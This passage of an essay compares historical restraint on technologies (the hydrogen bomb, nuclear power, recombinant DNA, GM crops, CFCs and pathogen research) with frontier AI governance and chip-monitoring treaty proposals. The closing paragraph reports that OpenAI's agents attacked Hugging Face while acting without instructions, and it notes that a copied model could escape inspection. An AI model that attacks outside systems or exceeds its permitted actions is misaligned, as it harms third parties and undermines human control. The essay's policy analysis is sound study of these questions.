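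The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review of the riskiest proposals, but only a handful of projects went through it. The unresolved dispute over whether the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory later made the subject much more partisan. The Biden administration issued broader rules in 2024. In May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the rules within 120 days. The agencies missed that deadline. Trump also ended federal funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern". Funding conditions do not directly bind private laboratories that take no federal money, which was also a gap in the 1976 guidelines.

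### What went with restraint

The table shows how far restraint went in each case and which of four conditions that might favour it were present. The last row adds frontier AI.

| Technology | Restraint | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Limits that others can check | Visible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen bomb | None in 1950 | Yes, two states | Atomic bombs, but officials disagreed | Tests, but not research | Only from smaller bombs |
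| Civil nuclear power | Tighter rules and little new building in the US | Yes | Coal and gas | Yes | Yes, an accident with little measured harm |
| Recombinant DNA | Short pause, then rules that loosened | Yes, at first | No, but safer bacteria | Mostly through grants | No |
| Modified crops in the EU | Six-year freeze, then little cultivation | Yes | Ordinary crops | Yes, by genetic tests | No, but food scares nearby |
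| CFCs | Almost complete phase-out | Yes | Yes, within years | Production and trade | Yes, the ozone hole |
| Enhanced pathogens | Funding pauses and reviews | Yes, at first | Partly, through safer methods | Mostly through grants | Disputed |
| Frontier AI | Mostly voluntary, with disclosure laws | Yes | Older or specialised AI, for some uses | Perhaps, through chips and data centres | Incidents, but no catastrophe |

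Limits are easier to negotiate when there are few producers, but this cannot explain the differences between the technologies in the table, because all of them had few producers when governments first faced the choice. Visible harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Biologists paused their experiments over a danger that nobody had seen, and governments built the hydrogen bomb even after atomic bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities.

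Restraint lasted longest where cheap substitutes let people go on refrigerating food, eating or switching on the lights without the restricted technology. Limits that could be checked helped most when countries had to trust one another to comply. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, partly because the United States had nuclear ones. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons worldwide but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme in violation of it.

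Officials also feared rivals more when deciding on the hydrogen bomb than when deciding on CFCs or modified maize, because giving up either of those would not expose a country to conquest. American officials who describe AI as a race for dominance treat it more like the bomb, while those who see it mainly as a source of growth can more easily accept restraint.

Six cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments and companies have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies, including many that people at the time thought inevitable. He has listed about 160 candidate cases but says many need much more analysis. Some of the technologies may have failed because they cost too much or did not work well, and those cases would provide little evidence about deliberate restraint.

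### What caution cost

Critics of caution can argue that avoiding nuclear power leads to more deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If so, people died because countries used coal in place of reactors they chose not to build. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. Radiation from Three Mile Island did not kill nearly that many people.

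The argument about genetically modified crops is similar. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that these crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with the largest gains in poorer countries. Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist, argues that European attitudes discouraged African governments from approving such crops. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay of Golden Rice, which is modified to provide vitamin A.

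Defenders of caution reply that restraint did less harm than these figures suggest. American utilities were cancelling reactors because of cost before 1979, and governments could have saved many of the same lives by cleaning up coal plants. Golden Rice had technical problems, including disappointing yields in early field trials, so it might have been late anyway. Nuclear power's good safety record comes from reactors built under strict rules, so it does not show how safe reactors would have been under looser ones.

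The replies lower the estimates, but caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops probably still led to deaths, which officials rarely counted when making decisions. A country could survive the worst accidents with these technologies, though, so these deaths are a weaker argument against delaying AI when the delay makes extinction less likely.

### How far the comparisons reach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that many use the comparison to supply concepts, warn against past failures or make bold proposals seem possible, none of which requires the technologies to be closely alike. One such warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan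 as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see an AI agreement that froze the American lead in much the same way.

Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, argues that Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project shows how hard it is to protect a lead. If ideas leak as quickly from AI companies, rivals will stay close behind, and a country that plans to do its safety work at the last moment will have little time for it. Amodei's plan to use part of the American lead for safety work therefore depends on much better security than Los Alamos had.

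Several proposals borrow more directly from arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. People could still use existing models. Under the similar pause that Gan analyses, each country would declare its computing power and inspectors would count the chips.

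An AI treaty could track chips much as nuclear treaties track uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find. A finished model is also a file that can be copied, so inspectors who accounted for every chip could still miss a stolen model.

Historical cases also have problems that better research cannot fully remove. Nobody can test what would have happened if the 1950 decision had been different, so York's alternative histories remain educated guesses. Researchers choose cases knowing how they ended, and famous cases are probably unusual. The record cannot include a technology that killed everyone who might have written about it, so it will make extreme risks look smaller than they were.

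AI has a combination of features that none of these technologies had. It is useful in almost every industry, so a broad limit would cost far more than a ban on one chemical or one bomb. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. It can help design its own successors, which could leave officials much less time than the five months between the Soviet test and Truman's decision. Unlike a reactor, seed or bomb, it can also act without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.
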